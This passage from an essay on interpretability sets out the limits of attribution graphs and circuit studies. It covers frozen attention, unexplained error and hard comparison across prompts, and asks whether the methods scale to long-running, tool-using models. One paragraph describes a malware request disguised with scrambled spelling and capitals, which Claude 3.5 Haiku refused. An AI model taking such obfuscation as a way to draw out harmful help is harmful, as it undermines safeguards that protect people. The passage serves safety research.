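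Fixing the attention weights also removes part of the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there, which is what the induction circuit explains. On a multiple-choice question, the graph also left out how the model recognized the right option.

The method works worst on the kind of input where coverage matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was unexplained error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They also warn that even a substitute network with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's, and so could diverge from the model on other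 inputs.

Comparing many graphs is also difficult. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They often group similar features by hand, which makes it harder to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism. The underlying weights between features are the same for every prompt. These weights were informative for addition, but the researchers found most of them hard to interpret. If a program could reliably tell whether a graph contains a given mechanism, 1,049 randomly drawn graphs would support the same kind of bound as before, for the distribution they came from.

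### The models people use in late 2026

Most of the circuits in these studies come from GPT-2 small or open models with at most 8 billion parameters. A few experiments used models with about 70 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but it is old by late 2026, and its published graphs cover only selected prompts.

The models people now use are much more capable, and they often reason at length before answering, call other programs and work on one task for hours. The usual circuit study examines a single next token after a short prompt. Sun's result on sports statements suggests that written reasoning could make a model's processing more consistent, but written reasoning also gives an explanation many more chances to fail. If a task takes 100 steps and a circuit explanation fails independently on 1 percent of them, it will fail at least once in about 63 percent of tasks. The prompt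 at each step also includes text the model wrote, so even a developer who knew what users would ask could not list all the inputs in advance.

Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the important failures that behavioral tests handle badly. Testing the circuits on newer models would help, and so would changing how researchers test older models. Researchers could choose a circuit and an internal measure using some kinds of prompt, publish predictions for kinds drawn at random from real use, and only then run the model on those prompts.
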